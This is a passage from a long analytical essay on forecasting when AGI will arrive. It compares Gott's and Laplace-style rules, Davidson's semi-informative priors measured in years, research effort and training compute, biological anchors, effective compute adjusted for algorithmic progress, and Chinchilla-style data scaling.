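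The same argument works with births in place of years. Bostrom sets it out in *The Doomsday Argument* using a "population clock" that advances by one with each birth. With about 60 billion births so far, the 95% range is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births. To turn births into dates, a forecaster needs a future birth rate. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) puts the recent rate at close to 140 million a year. At that rate, the range would be about 11 to 16,000 years.

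The midpoints are further apart still. Humanity has an even chance of lasting another 200,000 years if the forecast is measured in years, but only about 430 years if it is measured in births. Sixty billion births over 200,000 years is an average of 300,000 a year, and the current rate is more than 450 times that, so births are accumulating far faster than they used to. Faster population growth would bring the predicted end nearer, as Scientific American notes. Using compute as the axis has the same effect on the forecast of AGI, but compute's recent rate of increase is only about twice its average.

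Gott uses both axes in the same article. He counts years to predict how long humanity will last. He counts people to estimate the chance that we will colonise the galaxy, which he puts at about one in a billion because colonisation would place everyone alive today among the first billionth of all humans. Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, notes that the argument can use lifespan, births or any other measure of history, but considers birth order the most natural. If each of us is a random human, every place in the birth order is equally likely, but dates near the end are more likely than earlier ones because most people in a growing population live then. This is a reason to prefer births, though Lacki rejects the argument. The reason depends on treating each of us as a random human, and a forecast of when developers will build AGI has no equivalent premise.

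The main criticism of Gott's method is that it ignores everything we know about a thing except its age, and this applies on either axis. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, imagines arriving by mistake at a stranger's fiftieth birthday party. Gott's rule gives the stranger an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150. Caves says the error is applying a statement about things of unknown age to one whose age we know. Half of dogs picked at random are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a particular old dog an even chance of doubling its age.

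*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes bets that Caves offered Gott to test Gott's rule. In 1999, Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked the six that were over ten years old. For each of the six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that his rule applied to a dog chosen at random from the list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

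Gott accepts that statistics on past deaths predict a person's lifespan better than his formula does, and he recommends the formula mainly where no actuarial data exist, as with the human race. Bostrom replies that we have plenty of other relevant information about humanity's prospects. Caves allows the formula only when the forecaster cannot identify any time scale, such as a dog's normal lifespan, in the phenomenon.

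For AI, even that condition depends on the axis. A forecaster who knows of no relevant scale in plain FLOP must give every tenfold increase in compute the same 90% chance of producing AGI. One who knows of no relevant scale in orders of magnitude, counted from a chosen start, must give each new order of magnitude a smaller chance than the last. Nobody can hold both views, so a claim to know of no relevant scale has to be about one axis or the other. Caves adds that watching how a phenomenon develops usually improves a prediction more than refining the prior does. Someone choosing between years and compute can likewise look at what has driven AI progress so far.

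## Elapsed time as the axis

Applied to years alone, the repaired rule gives a 12.5% chance that AGI arrives in the ten years from late 2026. Davidson's model adds a judgement of how hard AGI would have looked before anyone tried to build it, and gives a chance below 3% on the same axis. Davidson also runs the model on research effort and training compute, making it the most developed attempt to answer one question on several axes.

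Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Once a year this person learns how much research and compute went into AI and that nobody has built AGI, but hears nothing about what AI systems can do. He asks what probability this person should give, after 2020, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

### The four inputs

In the model, as in Laplace's rule, each trial in a series has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a start date, before which failures don't count, and a definition of a trial, which sets the axis. A trial can be a calendar year or a fixed percentage increase in research or compute. The forecaster also chooses a first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds, and a number of virtual successes, which determines how firmly they hold to that estimate as trials fail.

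If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

1 / (N + n/v)

Suppose a forecaster starts with an estimate of 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. The estimate falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/105 with ten, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson finds the reaction too weak with ten and too strong with a tenth, and prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. With an unlimited number of virtual successes, failures would not change the estimate and the hazard would stay constant.

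Laplace's rule is the special case with one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/2. Under that rule, the participants at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson rejects this because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The estimate remains too high even after decades of failure, because those failures are the forecaster's only reason for doubt.

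### The calendar-year forecast

With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial also fails is (N − 1 + n)/(N + n). Multiplying the chances for m trials in a row cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of AGI in the next m years, after n years without it, is therefore

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Davidson's central estimate of the first-trial probability is 1/300. There were 64 years without AGI from 1956 to 2020, so the chance of AGI in the next 16 years, by the end of 2036, was 16/379, or 4.2%. Laplace's values give 16/81, or 20%.

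The formula differs from the repaired rule, t/(T + t), only by adding N − 1 to the denominator. A first-trial probability of 1/300 has the same effect as adding 299 years without the event, as if the record had begun in 1657. Laplace's rule adds one such year. The 64 real years make up less than a fifth of the combined record, so they barely change the forecast. Without them, the chance for a 16-year period would be 5.1%.

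Six more years without AGI change the forecast for a period of fixed length even less. The chance of AGI within 16 years is 4.22% from the end of 2020 and 4.16% from the end of 2026. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6% (10/379) over the same six years, because the record is then 70 years long and only ten years remain. Nearly all of that fall comes from having fewer years left.

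The date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived becomes two years later with each year that passes without AGI, because a year has gone by and the forecaster also expects the remaining wait to be a year longer. The date was 2255 when judged from 1956 and is 2395 when judged from the end of 2026.

These figures assume that AGI will arrive eventually. Davidson also tries starting with a 20% probability that AGI is impossible. The years without AGI raise that probability only to 23% by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. A forecaster who had started with a first-trial probability of 1/10 would be 67% sure that AGI is impossible, because they would have expected it long before 2020.

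### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability of AGI from the history of other projects. The most relevant comparison, in Davidson's view, is with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. Eleven successful examples took a median of 75 years, but that figure leaves out the fields that failed. Allowing for this, Davidson's cautious estimate is a 25% chance of success in the first 100 years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. The optimistic estimate is 50% in the first 50 years, which corresponds to about 1/50.

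Two other comparisons set upper limits on AGI's first-trial probability. If history contains two developments that transformed work as much as AGI would, and AGI is less likely than "some such development", its probability should be below 1/130. Researchers may also have been pursuing about ten transformative technologies in 2020, and giving each a first-trial probability above 1/100 would mean expecting implausibly many breakthroughs per decade. The best data concern notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolved about one in 170 per year, but Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

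Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 but calls all four arguments fairly weak. The table shows the resulting chances of AGI by the end of 2036.

| First-trial probability | From end of 2020, counting since 1956 | From end of 2020, counting since 2000 | From end of 2026, counting since 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 43% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% | 5.6% |
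| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The case for starting in 2000 is that computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around then, for about $1 billion, so earlier failures are weak evidence. The later start matters only near the top of Davidson's range, because a forecaster who always expected a long wait learns little from the 44 years it leaves out.

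The record does little to narrow the range either. The chance of seventy years without AGI was 93% if the first-trial probability was 1/1000, and 59% if it was 1/100. That favours the lower figure by only 1.6 to 1, so two forecasters whose estimates differ sixfold can both cite this record as support.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an illustrated summary of the model, gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%, but that is roughly the forecast for 2036, not the input. A first-trial probability of 4% would have produced a forecast of 15%.

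### Counting research instead of years

In the second version of the model, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. Davidson bases this choice on an economic model of technological progress. If A is the level of AI technology and L is the number of researchers, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δLA^φ

Here δ is a constant, and φ describes how much past progress helps later research, or hinders it if φ is negative. Davidson assumes that φ is below 1, because the number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century while the growth rate of technology stayed roughly constant. Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time makes A proportional to R^(1/(1−φ)), where R is the total researcher-years so far. If φ is 0.5, for example, A grows with the square of R, and 1% more research improves technology by about 2%. Davidson also assumes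 that every 1% improvement in technology has the same chance of producing AGI, so every 1% increase in total research does too.

That chance still needs a value, and Davidson derives it from the calendar-year version. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by an average of 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. Davidson treats this as typical, and sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at 4.3% gets the same forecast as before. AI has grown faster. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades, and at that rate each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field. The 16 years to 2036 then count as 40, and the 64 years before them as 160:

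40 / (299 + 160 + 40) = 8%

The forecast rises by less than a factor of two and a half because the past failures also count for more. From the end of 2026, if research keeps growing at 11%, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 5% in this version.

The rise from 4% to 8% comes from the prior, not the change of axis. While research grows at a steady rate, the logarithm of total research rises in proportion to years, so the two axes differ only in their units. Davidson meant 1/300 for a typical field and then adjusted for AI's faster growth. A forecaster who used calendar years but started from 1/120 would also get 8%. One who had already considered AI's growth when choosing 1/300 should stay at 4%, and Davidson accepts that such a forecaster has reason to give the calendar-year version more weight.

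Davidson also considers treating each researcher-year as a trial, but rejects it. With research growing at 11% a year, the chance of AGI in the coming year would settle at about 10%, even after a thousand years of failure. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post introducing the model, reached much the same forecast through an argument like Gott's. If the number of people interested in AI timing grows exponentially, half of them live within one doubling of AGI's arrival. At 11% growth a doubling takes less than seven years, so anyone reasoning this way, in 1970 or in 2026, should give AGI even odds of arriving within seven years.

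### What a year measures

The number of years since 1956 is undisputed, and a forecast in years needs no conversion to dates. Research effort is much harder to measure. Estimates of its annual growth in Davidson's sources range from 3% to 21%, and the forecast for 2036 rises from 3.2% to 11% across that range. Elapsed time also comes closest to having a standard curve, because the histories of other technologies and of mathematical conjectures record how long people took. Davidson had no comparable data on how much research such projects needed, so the research-effort version had to borrow from the calendar-year version.

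The weakness of measuring by years is that each year counts the same, however much research is done in it. In one of Davidson's growth estimates, AI had ten researchers in 1956 and 22,400 who published in 2019, yet each of those years counts as one trial. Davidson does exclude years with no research, so a halt in research would stop the count.

The two versions give different forecasts under a partial slowdown. If the number of AI researchers stopped growing at the end of 2026, the research version's 5% chance of AGI by 2036 would fall to about 3.5%. If half of the researchers left and nobody replaced them, it would fall to about 2%. The calendar-year forecast would be 2.6% in every case.

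Davidson stops weighting years equally when the differences between them are extreme. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then equally would cut the forecast from 4.2% to 0.2%. Davidson calls this misleading because technology advanced so slowly in ancient times, and instead weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast is about 3%. The same reasoning applies, though less strongly, to the years since 1956, so anyone who accepts it needs a reason to weight 1975 and 2025 equally.

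### Whether there are any trials

In the comments on a forum copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, one reader objected that inventions don't come from repeated attempts with a constant chance of success. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric light bulb, however long they tried. The chance rose as people learned more about electricity and materials, until success was almost inevitable. Another reader replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments, each with much the same chance of working. The first reader answered that a constant chance might describe a short search like Edison's, but that his search came about 40 years after the first patent on an incandescent bulb and relied on everything learned before it.

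The objection is right about the early years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the model makes AGI more likely in the first year of AI research than in 2027, when the chance is 1/370. Davidson agrees that this is unrealistic and tests a version in which AGI requires several independent achievements. The yearly chance in that version starts close to zero, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. If the chance of AGI in the first 100 years stays at 25%, requiring two achievements raises the forecast for AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%, and requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9%. The forecast rises because the change moves probability from the 1950s and 1960s to later decades.

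Davidson also replies that the forecast does not need trials. It depends only on a survival function, in which the chance that AGI takes more than n years is 299/(299 + n). A forecaster can adopt that curve directly as an opinion about how long AGI will take. This answers the complaint that the trials are fictional, but Davidson concedes that without them there is no particular reason to prefer this curve to others. Davidson expects any reasonable alternative to change the result by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster keeps the same views about AGI's difficulty, the past failures and future growth, but admits that the argument is not conclusive.

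It also holds only for someone who doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Davidson illustrates this with Laplace's values, which give a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one achievement remains, 4% if two independent ones remain, and 0.8% if three do. Knowing what AI systems still cannot do could therefore matter far more than the shape of the curve.

The person in isolation has no such knowledge. Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is getting there, and that some people consider this the most important evidence. In 2021 this evidence suggested lower near-term forecasts. Davidson listed running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research among the tasks at which AI was not close to matching people, and suggested treating any years in which AGI seemed impossible as if they had already passed without it. Ruling out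 AGI until the end of 2025 would have lowered the calendar-year forecast from 4.2% to 2.9%. By late 2026, people in the industry disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived, and the same kind of evidence favoured a higher forecast. The 2.6% does not include this evidence, and Davidson offers such figures only as a starting point for someone who has not yet considered what AI can do.

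## Training compute as the axis

In the third version of Davidson's model, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. A tenfold increase is about 231 trials, and a training run that uses less compute than the record adds none. Davidson would rather count all the compute that AI research has ever used, but considers that total harder to measure and forecast.

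Davidson defines a trial as a percentage increase in record training compute because the compute needed for AGI could plausibly lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude. Davidson also assumes that each doubling yields roughly as much progress as the last. If a trial were a fixed number of FLOP, a tenfold increase in the record would contain nine times as many trials as all of history before it.

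### Borrowing a prior from research effort

Davidson derives the first-trial probability for compute from the research version of the model, using an exchange rate, X. One doubling of total research effort has the same chance of producing AGI as X doublings of the compute used in the largest training run.

Davidson estimates X, the number of compute doublings equivalent to one doubling of research, from an OpenAI analysis of ImageNet, a test of image recognition. Better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score 44-fold over seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Research growing at 11% a year roughly doubles in that time, so one doubling of research had the same effect as about 5.5 doublings of compute. Davidson's central estimate uses an X of 5.

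The rest of the calculation is easiest to follow in orders of magnitude. In the 299 imaginary years that stand for a first-trial probability of 1/300, research growing at the typical 4.3% would increase by 5.5 orders of magnitude, which are worth 27.3 orders of magnitude of compute when X is 5. Davidson starts the real record with the compute that $1 bought in 1956. By 2020 a dollar bought 10^11 times as much, and OpenAI had spent about $4.6 million on the largest run, the 3 × 10^23 FLOP that trained the language model GPT-3. Together these make 17.7 orders of magnitude without AGI. If compute became another hundred times cheaper by 2036 and the largest run then cost $100 million, there would be 3.3 more:

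3.3 / (27.3 + 17.7 + 3.3) = 7%

With a $100 billion run there would be 6.3 more, and Davidson's result rises to about 13%, compared with 4% for the same period in the calendar-year version. The exchange rate matters as much as the spending. With $100 million runs, an X of 1 gives 13% and an X of 10 gives 4.4%. Davidson suspects that the ImageNet figure is too low because it leaves out some contributions of research, such as new kinds of network.

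Davidson called $100 million a conservative assumption for spending on the largest training run and $100 billion an aggressive one, and gave the conservative one very slightly more weight. The conservative assumption held for about five years. It implied that the largest run of 2036 would use 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. Grok 4's training would have cost $7.7 billion at 2020 prices. It could have cost $100 million only if compute had become 77 times cheaper in five years, and Davidson expected a hundredfold fall in price to take sixteen.

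Anyone who accepted the conservative forecast in 2020 should therefore regard it as almost fully tested, because nearly all the compute that was supposed to give AGI a 7% chance has now been used. Adding that compute to the record gives 20.9 orders of magnitude without AGI. If the largest training run then grows fourfold a year, the ten years to the end of 2036 will add six more. The chance of AGI in that time is 6/(27.3 + 20.9 + 6), or 11%, compared with 2.6% in the calendar-year version and 5% in the research version. The repaired rule gave 22% for the same growth in compute, mainly because it leaves out the 27.3 orders of magnitude that represent AGI's expected difficulty.

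### Biological anchors

Davidson also sets the prior by asking how much computation produced human intelligence. Carlsmith's median estimate for matching the brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, a person's first thirty years amount to about 10^24 FLOP and two weeks to about 10^21. Davidson treats the two-week figure as the least compute that developers could need to run and debug a brain-sized system. Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution performed about 10^41 FLOP.

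If AGI has an even chance of arriving by 10^24 FLOP, the forecast for 2036 is 12%, averaged over the two spending assumptions. If the even chance comes only at 10^41 FLOP, the evolutionary estimate, the forecast rises to about 17%, because Davidson starts the record for that estimate at 10^21 FLOP, so only 2.5 orders of magnitude had passed without AGI by 2020, instead of 17.7. Davidson averages these two results with the 11% derived from research and the 22% from an even spread over orders of magnitude to get an overall compute forecast of 15%.

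Cotra's own model, a draft report from 2020, spreads probability over the number of FLOP needed to train transformative AI and does not use trials. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* describes the model as roughly assuming that training compute is the biggest bottleneck to transformative AI. Cotra combined several anchors for the compute needed, including a human lifetime, evolution, and neural networks of roughly the brain's size learning tasks of different lengths. Because no run so far has produced transformative AI, the forecaster removes the probability below the compute already tried and scales up the rest to total 100%.

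For example, Davidson's even spread gives each of the 20 orders of magnitude from 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP a 4% chance of containing the amount of compute AGI needs, and leaves 20% for more than 10^41. Grok 4's training run covers the first 5.7 of these orders of magnitude, so the forecaster removes their 22.8% and divides every other probability by the 77.2% that is left. The probability for each remaining order of magnitude rises from 4% to 5.2%, and the probability that AGI needs more than 10^41 FLOP rises from 20% to 26%. The chance of AGI within the next six orders of magnitude is then 31%, compared with 11% in the trial model.

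Both forecasts use the same axis and the same failures. But each failure lowers the probability of success at the next order of magnitude in the trial model and raises it in the even spread, where 10^41 is an upper limit much like the deadline at day 1,000.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued in December 2021 that the anchors provide almost no information. Brains and AI systems use power differently, so the brain's consumption of about 20 watts can't be used to forecast when AGI will arrive. He argued that they use computation differently too. He also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and expected machines to match it by around 2010. Supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s but were nowhere near human intelligence. Yudkowsky expected AGI to come from methods that nobody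 had yet invented, which might need far less compute than existing ones.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors to put rough bounds on the arrival date, not to pick a date. Bounds need only the weaker premise that a search on the scale of evolution would very probably find something that works, even if the brain does not resemble an AI system. Daniel Kokotajlo had already suggested leaving out the brain and asking what researchers could build with the methods of 2020 and a trillion times as much compute. This approach also produces a distribution over FLOP, which the forecaster can cut off in the same way.

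The objection about watts is a good reason to distrust any particular peak in Cotra's distribution, but it doesn't affect the cut-off. Yudkowsky's point about new methods is a stronger objection to the cut-off. A failed run of 10^24 FLOP in 2020 shows that 10^24 FLOP was not enough with 2020 algorithms, but it is little evidence about a run of the same size with better ones. Cotra allowed for this by assuming the compute requirement would halve every two to three years, but more recent estimates suggest that it has been falling several times faster.

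### Effective compute

A forecaster can account for better algorithms by adjusting training compute for software progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as a reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If developers need one-sixth as much compute as they did a year ago, a training run of 10^26 FLOP today is equivalent to one of 6 × 10^26 FLOP a year ago. The adjusted figure is called effective compute.

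Measuring gains in training efficiency requires a scale for comparing models tested on different benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) builds one from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best predict the scores. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The method uses no information about dates or compute, so it doesn't assume the trends it is used to measure. The paper estimates that efficiency improves roughly sixfold a year, which halves the compute needed to reach a given capability about every five months.

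The strongest evidence that raw FLOP has become a poor guide comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26. SB 1047 would have applied at that threshold, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now use it to define frontier models.

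In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Models below that level used less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, so they do not count as trials on Davidson's axis, where Grok 4, a less efficient model from 2025, sets the cut-off. Some of the most capable systems of 2026 therefore add nothing to the no-event evidence.

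Effective compute, which adjusts for algorithmic progress, can reverse the ranking of two models by raw compute. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 used, in November 2026, sixteen months after Grok 4's release. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, they would be 11 times more efficient by then. The run would equal 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP at July 2025 efficiency, about twice Grok 4's total.

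That calculation overrates Grok 4 if its algorithms were worse than was standard at the time. *What's going on with AI progress and trends*, a forum post from May 2025, observed that the largest pretraining runs then known, for Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, did not seem to have produced much better models than far smaller runs. It suggested that xAI's algorithms were probably somewhat worse than its rivals' and that OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4.5 was probably not very effective.

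The rate of sixfold a year is much less certain than the FLOP count it multiplies. An earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 averages only 2.5-fold a year, while *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates sixtyfold. A commenter objected that the sixtyfold estimate depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient algorithms with extra compute. The commenter argued that later models could easily match these two with much less compute, so the estimate exaggerates progress among the most efficient developers.

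The disagreement arises partly because efficiency gains depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares small LSTMs, the standard models before 2017, with small transformers, the kind that underlies current language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2017 gives about 77 times. In the paper's reconstruction, two innovations whose benefits vary with scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains, measured in orders of magnitude. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) also reports modest gains at a small scale. With 10^19 FLOP, better data improved efficiency 12-fold from 2019 to 2025 and better models improved it 3.7-fold, which together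 come to less than twofold a year.

Some algorithmic improvements save proportionally more compute in larger runs, so no single multiplier can convert every run into effective compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for one technique, which saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP and makes a run four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the distortion small because the runs they compare are close in size. The distortion could be larger for a forecaster who converts runs from the 1990s, because those runs were much smaller than recent ones.

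The result also depends on what counts as equal capability. Researchers often use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. 机器之心 reports that benchmarks show no comparable acceleration. Growth in effective compute would therefore have sped up sharply in 2026 if capability is measured by loss, but hardly at all if it is measured by benchmarks.

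### Compute outside pretraining

Pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks, which can raise its capability without improving its ability to predict text. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical pretraining losses, but Kaplan reports scores of 127, 142.5 and 149 for them on Anthropic's in-house capability index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. The scores of three successive Anthropic Sonnet models with the same loss rose from 130 to 140.5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a similar index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning.

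backslashN reports a clarification that Anthropic's figure of 10^26 includes reinforcement learning. Including it may change the total very little. If a developer increases reinforcement learning from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, the FLOP for the whole run rises by only 9%. A forecaster who thinks reinforcement learning now drives progress would have to give it its own axis or weight its FLOP more heavily.

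Run-time compute is the computation a model performs while someone uses it. Models such as o1 and o3 reason at length before answering, and users can often get better results by letting them reason for longer. On an axis that includes run-time compute, letting an existing model use more compute counts as a new trial, even if nobody trains anything. This especially matters when forecasting catastrophe, because people could cause one with a model that finished training years earlier.

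Davidson would have preferred total compute, which includes the experiments behind each algorithmic improvement as well as the final runs. Total compute keeps growing when a company uses better algorithms to shrink its largest run and puts the saved compute into research. For this reason Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. However, total compute remains hard to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, but a forecaster would need these figures from every developer.

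### How far each version moved in a year

The table compares these quantities over one year. The last column uses an illustrative 10% chance of AGI per order of magnitude.

| Version of the axis | Growth in a year | Orders of magnitude | Chance of AGI that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known run, year to December 2026 | none | 0 | 0% |
| FLOP in one run, if reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining | 1.09-fold | 0.04 | 0.4% |
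| Total compute, if yearly use triples | threefold | 0.48 | 5% |
| Largest run, on Epoch AI's trend since 2020 | fivefold | 0.70 | 7% |
| Effective compute, with runs of constant size | sixfold | 0.78 | 8% |
| Effective compute, with runs growing fivefold | thirtyfold | 1.48 | 14% |

Someone who begins the year with even odds between this 10% theory and no risk at all should end it at 46% on the fastest version of the axis. On the slowest version they should stay at 50%, because that axis has not advanced. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress widens the range further. If training runs stay the same size, algorithmic gains of 2.5-fold a year raise effective compute by 0.4 orders of magnitude, and sixtyfold gains raise it by 1.8.

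The 10% hazard represents a different theory in each row, so a forecaster who has chosen a hazard for the largest training run must convert it before applying it to effective compute.

### Where raw compute falls short

One advantage of using the largest run's training compute instead of elapsed time is that it stops growing when developers stop building larger models. It may also capture some algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues point out that compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and that many apparent gains in algorithms over time may come from running the same algorithms at larger scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* analyzes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so capability stagnates once compute stops growing.

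But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another explanation of the same findings. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If growth stopped, they could look for algorithms that work better at a fixed size. Kaplan's disclosure fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic's total research compute could have grown while its individual runs stayed below 10^26.

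If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier with less training compute than Grok 4 used, AGI could arrive without a larger training run. A forecaster who relied only on the size of the largest run would have given that outcome no chance. Effective compute avoids this failure only because researchers infer it from what models can do. Training FLOP can be counted before anyone tests the model, but effective compute already reflects test results, so a forecaster who uses it knows more than Davidson's isolated person does.

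## Data volume as the axis

Before anyone tests a model, its developers know how much data they trained it on, just as they know how many FLOP they used. A forecaster could therefore spread the probability of AGI over data volume without knowing what any model can do. But there are several ways to count data, and they give different totals for the same model.

The usual measure of data volume is the number of tokens a model is trained on, which counts a text again each time the developer repeats it. Counting distinct tokens leaves out the repeats, and counting human-written tokens also leaves out synthetic text, which is written by AI models. For reinforcement learning, one can count the tasks used in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, four of which share a training set of 22 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion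 of those tokens are synthetic, which leaves about 12 trillion tokens of human writing.

Developers also split text into tokens in different ways. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training set of 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other methods it compares. On a logarithmic axis, the difference is only about a tenth of an order of magnitude.

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year and that the largest contain tens of trillions of words. Published totals have stopped following this trend. Epoch AI lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3, from April 2025, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model a year later. Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this figure is doubtful because it lists 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day.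 Leading developers often keep their dataset sizes secret, so forecasters have to infer them from compute.

### How compute determines the best amount of data

Training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, compute is

C ≈ 6ND

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters to find the best balance. They analysed the results in three ways and each time found that parameters and training tokens should grow in about equal proportion as compute increases, so each should grow roughly as the square root of compute.

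One of the three methods fits a formula to the pretraining loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The other terms shrink as the model gets larger and as it sees more data. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that the fitted values of α and β are nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the budget. With α at 0.35 and B at 2.85 times A, this ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

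Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result against Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter as many parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other researchers have replicated the finding that parameters and tokens should grow together, although the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower for higher-quality text.

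### Why the forecast stays at 22%

At 20 tokens per parameter, D is √(20C/6). A run with Grok 4's compute would use about 41 trillion tokens. The compute axis that gave a 22% chance of AGI within ten years started at 5 × 10^5 FLOP, which corresponds to about 1,300 tokens. Between those two points compute grows by 21 orders of magnitude and data by 10.5. Six more orders of magnitude of compute would bring three more of data, and the rule t/(T + t) gives

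3 / (10.5 + 3) = 22%

The forecast is the same because the distance already covered and the distance ahead have both halved. Any other fixed exponent would also cancel, as it did for the iron cubes. Under a scaling rule from 2020, the recommended number of tokens grows only 1.8 times for each tenfold increase in compute, about a quarter of an order of magnitude, and the forecast would still be 22%.

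Using data volume instead of compute can therefore change the forecast only if developers depart from a fixed rule relating the two, which they have done repeatedly. Until 2022 they spent most of their additional compute on larger models. Gopher used about twice as much compute as GPT-3 but the same 300 billion tokens. A forecaster using compute would have counted the absence of an event after Gopher as new evidence, while one using data would not.

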